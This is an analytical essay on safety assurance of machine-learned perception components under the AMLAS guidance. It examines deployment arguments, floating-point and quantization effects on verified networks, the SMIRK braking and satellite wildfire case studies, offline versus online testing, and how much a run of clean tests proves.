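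An engineer who recorded only whether the car stopped would judge the detector wrongly in both tests. A team that follows AMLAS 2021 can avoid this by logging what the detector reported, and when, in every scenario, which would give it evidence about both requirements. But the guidance doesn't explicitly call for this logging, and the list of inputs to Stage 6 includes the system safety requirements but not the separate document containing the requirements allocated to the component.

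The drawback of the 2025 version is that a team could complete much of Stage 6 without driving the car. If the integration tests repeat the Stage 5 tests on the right computer, engineers can run them on a bench with stored images. They would learn nothing about how the tracker, the decision module and the brakes work with the detector. Someone else has to test that, so Paterson and colleagues insist that engineers combine AMLAS with other guidance, such as SACE or ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles.

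Paterson and colleagues do not apply the narrower scope consistently. In their overview, they still describe Stage 6 as determining whether the component meets "system level safety requirements" in the operational system, and they leave G6.1 almost unchanged. A manager who reads only the top claim could reasonably think that somebody has tested the car.

AMLAS 2025 also drops the erroneous behaviour log and the claims about tolerating errors. G6.4 covers violated assumptions, such as a detector running in the dark. It doesn't cover the misses that the allocated requirement permits, which the detector makes even when every assumption holds. Leaving those misses to the engineers responsible for the whole system can be a sensible division of work, provided that they know they have to handle them. A team using the 2025 version would do well to keep the 2021 log and pass it on to those engineers.

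### Whether the top claim follows in AMLAS 2021

The upper part of the 2021 argument is sound but not very informative. If the component satisfies its requirements throughout operation (G6.3), then G6.1 is obviously true. G6.3 follows just as obviously from G6.6, which states that the system's design ensures the requirements are satisfied throughout operation and is hardly weaker than G6.3. The substantive inference is at the bottom, where engineers move from a list of scenarios and a list of errors to a claim about everything the car will encounter.

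Suppose again that the detector does not recognise people in wheelchairs. None of the team's scenarios includes a wheelchair, and the problem isn't in the erroneous behaviour log. The car passes every test scenario, and it passes the design review because it monitors every logged error and responds well to each, but G6.1 is still false.

Two justifications are supposed to exclude this case. The team explains in J6.1 why the scenarios are sufficient and in J6.2 why the list of erroneous behaviours is sufficient. The argument relies on these justifications to cover everything the engineers did not test or predict.

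More testing helps less than one might expect. If the car completes 300 scenario runs without a failure, and those runs are a random sample of real driving, the team can be 95% confident that the car fails in fewer than about 1% of such situations (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A failure rate near 1% would be far too high for a car that meets pedestrians every day. The runs also wouldn't be a random sample, because engineers choose the scenarios. These scenarios may include more hard cases than a typical day's driving, which makes a clean result more impressive but also prevents the team from calculating a real-world failure rate directly from it.

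So the scenario tests can support G6.1 only in combination with the much larger body of test results from Stage 5. Hawkins and colleagues clearly intend this, since they explain that integration should preserve requirements the model already satisfied, but the Stage 6 diagram has no claim that it does. AMLAS splits the overall claim about the component into an argument about development and an argument about deployment, and G6.1 repeats the overall claim almost word for word. If G6.1 is taken literally, a team that had proved it would not need the development argument.

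G6.1 is better read as a conditional claim that the component will still satisfy the allocated requirements in the car if the model meets its ML safety requirements and those requirements correctly restate the allocated ones. The two halves of the safety case then depend on each other, and a mistake in translating the requirements from metres to pixels also undermines the deployment argument.

### Whether it follows in AMLAS 2025

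The 2025 argument depends even more on the earlier stages. With the missing step included, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The model met the allocated requirements under the conditions in which the team tested it.
2. No difference between those conditions and the car affects whether it meets them (G6.2 and G6.3).
3. If the conditions change later, the through-life process will deal with the change (G6.4).
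4. Therefore the deployed component satisfies its allocated requirements (G6.1).

Steps 1 and 2 together imply that the component satisfies its requirements on the day the engineers install it. But the evidence for step 2 is limited, because engineers can only compare the car with the assumptions that somebody wrote down.

Suppose the developers' images store each pixel's colours in the order red, green, blue, while the car's camera software supplies them as blue, green, red. A red stop sign would reach the detector as a blue one. If the engineers repeat the verification tests on the car's computer with the stored images, the detector passes, because those images never go through the camera. G6.2 is false, because it covers any difference in the software. But if nobody entered the colour order in the assumptions log, the validation report will look complete. A short drive with the real camera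 would probably expose the fault.

A good test plan would include such a drive. Paterson and colleagues allow for it, because G6.5 requires tests sufficient to ensure that the assumptions about the target system hold. Again, whether a team plans one depends on whether it considered that the camera could differ.

Step 3 has a different weakness, because a system can manage a problem acceptably without satisfying the requirement. In fog, for example, the car might slow to walking pace and ask the driver to take over. That may well be safe, but the detector still isn't finding pedestrians, so it doesn't satisfy its allocated requirement. The 2021 argument has the same flaw in G6.9, where an acceptable system response is supposed to help show that the component's requirements hold.

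Engineers could fix this fairly easily by giving G6.1 the same limit as the overall claim for the component, which applies only "in the defined environment". A separate claim could then state that the car recognises when it has left that environment and stays safe. Engineers would no longer have to count a handover to the driver as a success for the detector.

### Premises without evidence beneath them

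GSN has a mark for an "undeveloped" claim, one whose support is still to come. Gaps are harder to see when a pattern supports a claim with only a justification or omits the claim. The table lists the premises of all three kinds in the two deployment arguments.

| Premise | Version | Support in the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The operating scenarios are sufficient (J6.1) | 2021 | A written justification |
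| The list of erroneous behaviours is sufficient (J6.2) | 2021 | A written justification, which the system safety analysis may inform |
| Simulations represent the real system well enough (G6.5) | 2021 | None in the diagram; the text calls for evidence |
| The record in operation satisfies the requirements (G6.7) | 2021 | None; the text sends the reader to other York guidance |
| The system monitors errors and responds acceptably (G6.8, G6.9) | 2021 | None in the diagram; the text calls for evidence of a safe response |
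| The integration tests are sufficient (G6.5) | 2025 | The test plan, which contains the team's own justification |
| The assumptions log is complete | 2025 | No claim |
| A through-life process will manage violated assumptions (G6.4) | 2025 | The assumptions log, as context |
| The model met its requirements before integration | Both | No claim in Stage 6; the development argument covers it |

Some gaps are inevitable in a pattern, because its designers can't know what evidence a particular team will have. The team is meant to fill the empty place under G6.9, and a competent reviewer will notice if it stays empty. The justifications are riskier because they can look finished when they are not. According to the University of York, the Visio tool removes the mark showing that a justification still needs filling in once a user changes the placeholder text or attaches a file. Writing "We consulted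 experts" would be enough to remove it. A reviewer should therefore treat J6.1 and J6.2 as claims and ask for evidence: who proposed the scenarios, what accident data they used, and how many new kinds of error turned up in the last round of tests. If new kinds are still appearing at a steady rate, the list of errors is not complete.

Much of the 2025 argument depends on the assumptions log being complete. Paterson and colleagues suggest using the log as evidence that the monitoring requirements are complete and correct. It can show that the team has planned a monitor for every assumption on the list, but not that the list includes every assumption. For that, the team would need an independent check, such as a review by engineers who built the camera and the tracker and had no part in training the model.

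## Whether the model on the target hardware is the model that was verified

Testers can run the pedestrian detector on a workstation in Stage 5, but in the car a smaller computer runs a converted copy on images from the car's own camera. The Stage 5 evidence applies to the car only if the copy finds the same pedestrians, or nearly the same ones, in time.

Two claims in the AMLAS Stage 5 argument pattern address whether the deployed model matches the verified one. G5.6 is the claim that the test platform represents the target platform well enough. G5.8 applies to formal verification, in which engineers prove a property of a mathematical description of the network. It is the claim that this description sufficiently represents the trained model and its operating environment. In the AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues ask for evidence for both claims but don't develop either further.

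### What changes on the way to the car

The arithmetic can change when a model moves to the target hardware. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round the result of each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In single precision, the 32-bit format that many networks use, the answer is 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 has too many digits to store and is rounded to 2²⁴. In double precision (64 bits), the answer is 1. A computer that does the subtraction first gets 1 in either format.

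A network adds up long lists of numbers, and rounding makes its output depend slightly on the order of the additions. That order varies with the processor, the library, the compiler's optimisations and even the number of images in a batch. On some parallel hardware it varies from one run to the next. Libraries also use different methods for the same step. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) compared five implementations of one common operation, all available through PyTorch, and found that they usually made different rounding errors.

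Changes to the image can matter much more than rounding. Suppose the developers' software shrinks each image by averaging neighbouring pixels, while the car's software keeps every second pixel. The legs of a distant pedestrian, one or two pixels wide, may then disappear before the image reaches the network. A different camera also changes the noise, blur and colours. The model file is the same in both cases, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

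The model's output may also arrive too late. Hawkins and colleagues cite a vehicle control loop whose worst-case execution time, the longest it can take, must stay within its limit in every scenario. They also warn about delays in fetching data from other systems over a network.

The example car's camera delivers an image every 100 milliseconds. If the detector needs 150 milliseconds per image on the car's computer, it can process only two images out of three. The 21 chances to find a pedestrian, calculated earlier for a dry road, fall to 14. A detector that averages 80 milliseconds would still be too slow if it occasionally took 400 because another program was using the processor. Testing alone can't establish the maximum processing time, because the longest time measured may not be the longest possible.

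### The stop-sign detector in TensorFlow Lite

In the stop-sign example from Paterson and colleagues, the developers work in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and the car's computer uses a lighter library, TensorFlow Lite. Converting the network to TensorFlow Lite quantizes its weights, rounding each one to one of a small set of values.

A weight stored in 8 bits, a common choice, can take at most 256 values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the compiler spreads 255 values evenly over that range, the values are about 0.0079 apart, and a weight of 0.3012 becomes 0.2992. The error can be as large as 0.004, more than 100,000 times the largest rounding error for a weight of that size in single precision. Many of these errors cancel out, and a quantized network can still be accurate, but the team has to test whether it is.

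Paterson and colleagues propose rerunning the verification tests on the car's computer. Their example is hypothetical, so they have no scores from before or after the conversion.

The remedy is a good one because the results cover the quantization, the compiler and the library together, so nobody has to predict the effect of each. The tests now run on the real computing hardware, so that part of G5.6 needs little further argument. If the testers also record how long each image takes to process, they get some evidence about speed.

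A converted model can meet its requirement and still have changed in a way that matters. Suppose the verification set has 10,000 frames with a stop sign within 80 metres. The original detector finds the sign in 9,600 of them and the converted one in 9,550, so both meet the 95% requirement. The converted detector may miss the sign in just 50 frames where the original found it, or it may miss 300 of those and find 250 that the original missed. If the 300 all show signs in fog, the car has become more dangerous in fog. Testers can easily check this by comparing the two detectors' results frame by frame.

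If the converted detector fails verification and the developers adjust the compiler settings until it passes, they have used the verification data for development, and the detector may do better on those images than on new ones. It would be better to tune the conversion on the internal test data and keep the verification data for the final version.

Rerunning the tests with stored images also leaves out the camera. If the detector runs alone on the computer in bench tests, it may run faster than it would in the car, where the tracker and decision module may need the same processor.

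Paterson and colleagues propose using DeepCert in Stage 5. This tool represents the amount of fog as a number and can prove that no fog below a certain level makes the network misclassify any image in the verification set. Quantization changes the weights, so a proof about the TensorFlow network doesn't apply to the converted one. Running DeepCert on the car's computer wouldn't solve this unless the team also gave it the quantized weights.

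### How a proof can fail in floating point

Formal verification of image networks often checks robustness, meaning that small changes to an image don't change the label the network gives it. The verifier considers every image within a set distance of a given one and looks for the smallest margin by which the right label's score exceeds the next-highest score. If that margin is above zero, no image within that distance gets a different label.

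This reasoning is correct in exact arithmetic. But if the smallest margin is 0.0000001 and rounding can shift the scores by 0.000001, the computer may mislabel an image that the proof covers.

Jia and Rinard demonstrated such failures in 2020 with the verifier MIPVerify, on networks that classify handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They adjusted the brightness of an image until MIPVerify could only just verify it as robust, then looked for a mislabelled image near the point where the margin was smallest. They searched separately for each PyTorch implementation because rounding errors differed between them.

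In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) used a verifier that computes in exact fractions and has been formally proved correct. It still issued false certificates, because the networks themselves round their arithmetic. In single precision, the failures he found were at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. When he searched at the distances people normally use for these networks (0.141 to 0.3), he found no false certificate for any test image.

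At half precision (16 bits), the failures occurred at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. The smallest possible change to one colour value of one pixel is a distance of about 4 × 10⁻³ on the same scale. Rounding errors at half precision can therefore matter for differences that occur between real camera images.

Someone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray altered the digit network so that at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false, while its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. He found 204 and 370 false certificates for altered versions of two other networks. Szász and colleagues built networks that were 98.11% accurate at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another.

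These networks are not typical, but they are relevant to a team that buys its detector from a supplier it doesn't fully trust. Rerunning the tests on the car's computer would immediately expose a network whose accuracy collapses there, but it probably wouldn't expose one like Murray's, whose accuracy is almost normal.

### What verifiers do about rounding

Many well-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou, still assume exact arithmetic, according to Murray. Others allow for rounding, which makes it harder to certify an image. Murray compared his method with GPUPoly, an existing verifier that allows for rounding. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network labels correctly and the verifier certifies as robust.

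| Images | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, single precision | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 90.46 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 0.02 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 0.02 |

Murray's method clearly loses less, although the comparison isn't exact because GPUPoly had to certify a smaller range of changes. At half precision, neither verifier certified anything. The networks were small and simple, and Paterson and colleagues say formal verification doesn't yet scale to many of the networks used in industry.

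Engineers could instead verify the program that runs the network, including its number formats. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that earlier attempts had mixed results. Their tools scaled poorly to large networks and produced many wrong answers in some settings.

Szász and colleagues raise the more basic objection that an allowance for rounding in one order of operations may not cover another. They tried ten verifier configurations on their altered networks, and all ten missed the behaviour that depended on precision. They expect that a verifier for real devices will need strong assumptions, such as a fixed order of operations. Murray's method also assumes standard rounding, and he leaves specialised low-precision processors, which a car's computer may well use, to future work.

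Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks as a solution. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as none grows too large to store, so a proof about a quantized network can match the device's calculations exactly. This works only if the device does all the network's arithmetic in whole numbers, rather than just storing the weights that way. Quantizing the stop-sign detector means testing it again, but it could make a new proof more trustworthy.

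Until better tools arrive, a team can compare the smallest margin in its proof with the largest difference in scores between the workstation and the car's computer. If the margin is a thousand times larger, rounding is unlikely to matter. This is reasonable evidence for G5.8, though not a proof.

### A wildfire detector tested before launch

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applies AMLAS to a network meant to find fires from orbit. Eight small satellites would photograph a region such as Oregon, check the images on board for fires and send a short text alert to the ground.

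The system has two hazards. The emergency services may miss a fire, or they may respond to a false alarm and be unavailable for a real fire. The network therefore has to identify 95% of real fires and raise no more than 52 false alarms a month, the average for FIRMS, NASA's existing alert service. It also has to locate each fire to within six pixels.

In Stage 5, a separate organisation collected the verification images. The network failed on every urban image, producing many false detections in each, and the team recorded this as a limit on the network's use.

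No satellite carried the network yet, so the team limited Stage 6 to a simulation that included some of the real hardware. According to the University of York's *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*, they ran the network on the computer intended for space and simulated a pass over the region, using images from Landsat-8, a satellite already in orbit.

The test therefore used the real computer, but with Landsat-8 images instead of images from the planned camera. Each Landsat-8 pixel covers 30 metres of ground. The planned camera's images cover 32.5 by 19.6 kilometres, and the network's input frame is 2100 by 1575 pixels, or roughly 12 to 15 metres per pixel. Unless the satellite shrinks its images first, fires will be about twice as many pixels wide as those in the training images. The university advises developers to compensate for differences in image processing and,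 if necessary, to train and test again.

The published test results also don't show whether the network is fast enough, because they contain no processing times. The network has to process a frame every five seconds. Each frame is divided into about 1,450 tiles of 48 by 48 pixels, which leaves about 3.4 milliseconds per tile.

The team wanted to check the detections against FIRMS, but the two sets of images were taken too far apart in time. They instead judged all 921 detections by eye, using three standards of strictness.

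| Standard | Missed fires | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

The network easily met the requirement on missed fires, even by the critical standard. Hawkins and colleagues say it "marginally missed" the limit on false alarms by that standard, but its 96 false alarms were nearly twice the limit of 52. The counts also seem to come from a single simulated pass, while the limit is for a month. Two such passes would exceed the limit even by the moderate standard. About 1% of FIRMS detections are false, compared with 3% of the network's by the moderate standard and 10% by the critical one.

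It's also impossible to tell what effect the hardware had. In development, the network missed 8 fires and raised no false alarms on 1,000 labelled tiles. The false alarms in the simulation could be due to the new images, the different scoring or the space computer. Running the same 1,000 tiles on that computer would have isolated its effect.

The University of York also recommends simulating sensor faults and radiation-induced errors in electronics, and mentions that engineers may be able to update the weights in orbit, but these steps remained suggestions. Hawkins and colleagues planned to develop the deployment part of the safety case later, so their paper has no completed deployment argument. Paterson and colleagues later described the project as applying AMLAS "in full", which overstates the work on Stage 6.

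## Testing the integrated system against operating scenarios

On the road, the pedestrian detector's outputs affect the images it receives next, because a car that brakes is further from the pedestrian a moment later than one that doesn't. Tests on stored images leave out this effect, so engineers have to connect the detector to the tracker, the decision module and the brakes, and run a scenario to learn whether the car stops in time.

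### Model, integration and system tests

In a model test, testers give the model stored inputs and compare its outputs with labels. In an integration test, engineers connect the component to the components around it and check that they work together, for example that the detector's boxes reach the tracker on time and in the right coordinates. In a system test, they run the whole car through an operating scenario and compare its behaviour with the car's safety requirements. A system test can expose faults that the other two would probably miss. For example, if the tracker waits for ten detections before it reports a pedestrian, then at 10 frames per second the car would brake a second late, even if the detector was perfect and every message arrived correctly.

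Researchers also distinguish offline tests, in which testers fix the inputs beforehand, from online tests, in which the model's outputs influence its later inputs. Model tests are usually offline and system tests online.

AMLAS 2021 uses "integration testing" for all testing after the model tests. Borg and colleagues do the same for SMIRK, their simulated emergency braking system, and report its system tests as integration results.

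### Where to run the tests

Hawkins and colleagues mention four settings for these tests.

| Setting | What is real | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The software | Real sensors, brakes and road |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software and some hardware, such as the car's computer | The real road, and usually the car's real movement |
| Shadow deployment | The system and its environment | The effects of the system's own decisions |
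| Controlled trial | The system, with extra safeguards | Ordinary, unsupervised use |

AMLAS recommends testing on the actual system or with hardware-in-the-loop wherever possible, because some physical properties are very hard to simulate. For example, tyre grip changes with wear, and simulators often handle stray lidar reflections badly. Its examples of controlled trials include a six-month hospital trial of a system that diagnoses retinal disease, in which clinicians make the decisions and can override the system's advice, and a trial in which experienced drivers try out a lane-following system on a test track.

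A shadow deployment tests only part of the integrated system. If the braking car's detector runs in the background while a person drives, the team can find out whether it missed a pedestrian on a real street. But the car never acts on the detector's output, so this is still an offline test of the detector, with live images instead of stored ones.

In any setting, test results support the deployment argument only if the scenarios are sufficient (J6.1 in the AMLAS pattern) and the setting is representative of real use (G6.5). AMLAS applies the second premise only to simulations, although the other settings need it too. A dummy on a dry test track differs from a child on a wet street, and clinicians may check a system's advice more carefully during a trial than they will two years later.

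### SMIRK's requirements and data

SMIRK has a radar and a camera. When the radar finds an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and some simple rules reject physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, SMIRK brakes with full force.

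The main safety requirement is that SMIRK shall start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This rules out both missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something else. Borg and colleagues chose a very narrow operating domain: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and a top speed of 70 km/h. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

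All the data come from the simulator, and the car was stationary in every recording. The team took eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue and ran 616 scenarios with each, for a total of 4,928. In most scenarios, the figure crossed the road at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the rest, it moved along the road. Another 100 scenarios showed spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders.

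The team then divided the data by figure, so that nobody could tune the network to the figures in the verification data. The developers trained it on two men, a woman and the cylinders. The verification data contain a different woman, a child, a male road worker, cubes and pyramids. Engineers who had no part in developing the model led the verification. Testing on new figures is a good way to find out whether the network can handle unfamiliar people. But the 208,884 verification images show only three people, so they are much weaker evidence about the variety of human appearance than one might expect from so many images.

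### What the model tests found

The table shows the main requirements and the results on the verification data.

| Requirement | Pedestrian network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1 false detections per 100 images within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| At most 1% of five-image sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

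Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but their results do not support this, with or without the anomaly detector. Without it, there are twice as many false detections as the requirement allows. With it, 2.3% of sequences contain repeated misses. The written requirement allows at most 1%, but they compare the result with a limit of 3%. A reviewer could easily miss the discrepancy because the requirement and the result are in different parts of a long document.

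The team also divided the verification data into slices. The next table gives the number of missed pedestrians in each.

| Slice | Images | Missed by the network alone | Missed with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distances | 208,884 | 4,255 | 7,017 |
| Nearer than 50 m | 92,028 | 165 | 2,927 |
| 50 to 80 m | 65,330 | 45 | 45 |
| Running | 58,267 | 716 | 1,882 |
| Walking | 149,617 | 3,538 | 5,134 |
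| Touching the edge of the image | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |
| Men | 69,292 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Women | 69,291 | 74 | 87 |
| Children | 69,301 | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Pedestrians at the edge of the image are a more serious problem than children, although children look like the worst case. Someone who steps into the road from the side first appears at the edge, where the network missed 16% of pedestrians. These pedestrians also seem to account for all its misses at close range. With the anomaly detector in place, 4,035 of the misses involving children were more than 80 metres away, outside the range that the requirements cover.

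The figure for men is the most worrying. The only man in the verification data is the road worker, and the anomaly detector raised the number of images in which SMIRK missed him from 54 to 2,600. All the additional misses were within 50 metres, where they make up roughly 8% of his images. The detector is designed to reject unfamiliar objects, and the training data contained no road workers, so it sometimes rejected him even though he was a person. SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object that it has rejected once, so a single error could prevent it from braking for him at all. The erroneous behaviour log lists distant children and partly visible pedestrians, but not the road worker.

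The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unlike the training data. At close range the errors for cylinders and pedestrians overlapped, which the team attributes to a shortage of close-up training images. SMIRK therefore uses the anomaly detector only for objects at least 10 metres away. This limit matters little at normal speeds, because a car approaching at more than 2.5 m/s gets its four-second warning before it is within 10 metres of the object. It matters more when the car is moving very slowly or an object enters its path just in front of it.

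### What the system tests found

For the system tests, the team varied the figure, its starting point, distance, speed and direction, and the speed of the car. This gave 2,430 combinations with pedestrians and 324 with other shapes. The team selected 25 of the pedestrian combinations and 13 of the others by pairwise testing, which aims to include every pair of values (such as "child" and "running") at least once. They then repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values.

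In all 25 pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK sent the brake command as soon as the radar gave its warning. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before the impact. In the other, a woman 20 metres away ran straight towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s and hit her at 15.99 m/s.

Model tests could not have revealed either collision, because the network found both pedestrians immediately. In the second collision, the car and the woman were approaching each other at about 19 m/s, so they had about a second before they met. Hard braking throughout that second would have taken about 7 m/s off the car's speed, but Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK barely slowed it. They don't explain why, but either the radar gave its warning late or the brakes were slow to respond.

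Both collisions count as passes because the test required only that SMIRK start to brake. They may have been unavoidable, but a criterion based on impact speed would have been closer to the hazard and would have drawn attention to the second case.

The system tests also showed that the model tests had overstated the risk of SMIRK braking unnecessarily. Most of SMIRK's remaining "false detections" were boxes that marked a distant child but overlapped the true box too little to count as correct, and braking would have been right in those cases. In the system tests, SMIRK never braked for a cube or a cone.

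However, the system tests did not reveal the problem with the road worker. He appeared in four scenarios and their four variations, and SMIRK braked every time. Even if each run had carried an 8% chance of rejecting him, the probability of eight successes in a row would have been about 51% (0.92⁸ ≈ 0.51). A team can test the model on far more images than it can run system tests, so it needs both kinds of test.

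The choice of scenarios is also open to criticism. Six figures and five directions of movement make 30 pairs, and the 25 scenarios, with one pair each, cover 21 of them. The woman in the second collision is the only pedestrian who moves straight towards the car, and no scenario has a child doing so. In 13 of the 25 runs, the car started at 22 km/h or less, although the operating domain extends to 70 km/h.

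Borg and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their simulated world contains only what someone added to it, so it exposed the network to very few objects other than pedestrians. They gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every other object a crude spherical one, and they acknowledge that better signatures might have changed the results. Much of their advice concerns teamwork. Newcomers struggled to understand how a detected pedestrian could be a false detection, and the team had to agree on which score to use when choosing between trained networks, because the score determines the trade-offs between kinds of error.

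SMIRK's safety case leaves out the claim that the simulator represents the real system, which is reasonable because SMIRK is only meant to run in the simulator. A team putting SMIRK in a real car would have to add that claim and find evidence for it. Borg and colleagues expect their requirements to carry over, and the data and deployment stages to change the most.

### How far offline results predict online ones

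In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared offline and online tests of three public networks that turn camera images into steering angles. They ran each network through 90 simulated scenarios. Offline, they considered a network acceptable if its average error was below 2.5 degrees. Online, the network steered a simulated car and had to keep it within about a metre of the centre of its lane.

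| Network | Acceptable in both | Offline only | Online only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two kinds of test disagreed in 46% to 63% of scenarios, nearly always because the offline result was too favourable. In one scenario the steering error stayed below 1 degree in every image, but the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre because small errors in the same direction added up. An offline test can't detect this drift, since each new image comes from a car that is still in the right place.

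Overall, the networks failed 83% of the online tests. They failed 77% even among scenarios they had passed offline, so passing offline was hardly any reassurance. An offline failure was much more informative, because 74 of the 76 scenarios failed offline were also failed online. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as straight roads, under which offline tests would be enough, but their best rule for predicting whether offline and online results would agree was right only 71% of the time.

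Some of the disagreement arises because the offline score is an average over the whole drive, while the online score measures the worst moment. The networks, which had learned from real video, also drove poorly in this simulator, where the scenarios included rain, snow and fog. Even so, the rank correlation between the two scores, which doesn't depend on where the limits lie, was below 0.5 for all three networks.

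For a braking system, errors probably accumulate less. Missing a pedestrian doesn't move the car sideways, so the next image is nearly the same as it would have been. Offline tests here mainly leave out timing, meaning how long the tracker, the decision module and the brakes take, and how much road is left when they have finished.

### From the simulator to a physical car

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false confidence, when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, from false alarms, when it fails only in simulation. False confidence is more serious because it can get someone killed, while false alarms waste engineers' time.

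*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) tested three kinds of steering network on a 1:16 scale car and a simulated copy of it, using the same 11-metre track. All three could drive 50 laps without leaving the road. The team then degraded the camera images with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and noise, at five levels of severity, and drove one lap with each combination.

The physical and simulated cars did equally well or badly in 58% of the 285 pairs of laps. The physical car did worse in 27% and the simulated car in 15%. A safety case depends most on the laps that went well in simulation. Stocco and colleagues followed up 86 such cases, and the physical car left the road in 25 of them (29%).

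That figure reflects differences between networks as well as between the simulator and the real world, because the team trained a separate network for each setting. The team also ran only one lap per combination, so it's unclear how often the same car would have produced a different result on a second attempt. But the experiment does show that comparing steering angles alone can lead a team to conclude wrongly that its simulator matches the real world. In normal driving, the angles were statistically indistinguishable between the two settings, but the cars' paths differed significantly.

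Stocco and colleagues also measured how uncertain each network was during its successful simulated laps, and repeated on the physical track only the laps with above-average uncertainty. This halved the physical testing and still caught 21 of the 25 failures. They report missing 5% of cases, but that is a share of all 86 laps. The four missed cases are 16% of the failures, and in each one the car left the track and couldn't return. The method seems useful for deciding which tests to run first, but not for justifying the omission of tests from a safety case.

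More recently, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated the causes of the gap between simulation and real driving. They drove a small car around obstacles in four settings: full simulation, a real car with simulated sensor data, a real car with virtual obstacles inserted into its real sensor data (mixed reality), and fully real driving. Differences in sensor data affected the car's behaviour more than differences in how it moved. Mixed reality came closest to real driving and was the only one to reproduce the real failures.

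This is encouraging for pedestrian braking, because a team could drive a real car down an empty track and insert a virtual child into the camera images. That would test the real camera, brakes and tyres without endangering anyone. But the child would still be artificial, and the experiment used small cars indoors. All the networks also ran on a workstation, so the experiment didn't test the effects of using a car's own computer.

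Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, reported similar problems, describing lighting, shadows and reflections as costly or difficult to reproduce. The study notes that a simulator can be adequate for testing how a car plans its path but unsuitable for testing its perception.

How closely a network's errors in simulation match its errors on real data can depend on the network. Before their main experiment, Ul Haq and colleagues paired 92 simulated drives with stretches of real video that required similar steering. The average errors on the two differed by no more than 2.5 degrees in about 96% of the pairs for Autumn and Komanda, but in only 66% for Chauffeur. This tolerance was generous, since 2.5 degrees was also the largest error that an acceptable network could make in their later tests.

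Evidence for G6.5 must therefore address the specific claim that the simulator supports. For the braking car, the most direct evidence would come from running the same scenarios in the simulator and on a track, then comparing when the detector found the pedestrian and where the car stopped. Realistic images would not be enough without a check that the car passes and fails the same tests in both settings. Such comparisons are less common than one might hope. The 2026 review covers 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, and 94% of them report some measurement or validation, but only 61 combine different kinds of measure, such as how closely the images match and how the car behaves.

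### How much a run of passes proves

If a car passes n independent tests with no failures, the team can be 95% confident that its failure rate, the proportion of situations in which it fails, is below about 3/n. For 300 clean runs, this gives the 1% bound mentioned earlier. A car with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n tests. If p is so large that this chance is below 5%, a clean record is strong evidence against that value of p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

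| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

By this standard, SMIRK's system tests provide very little evidence. Even if its 13 scenarios with other shapes had been a random sample, the fact that SMIRK braked in none of them would only show that it brakes for fewer than about 21% of such objects (the exact formula gives slightly less than 3/n for small samples). Two of the 25 pedestrian scenarios ended in collisions, so the corresponding upper bound on the collision rate is about 23%.

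By the same arithmetic, road testing alone cannot establish that a self-driving car is safe. If human drivers caused one death per 100 million kilometres, a team would need 300 million kilometres without a death to show that its car was no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would take almost seven years to cover that distance, and a major software update could mean starting again. The 2026 review also puts the distance needed at hundreds of millions of kilometres.

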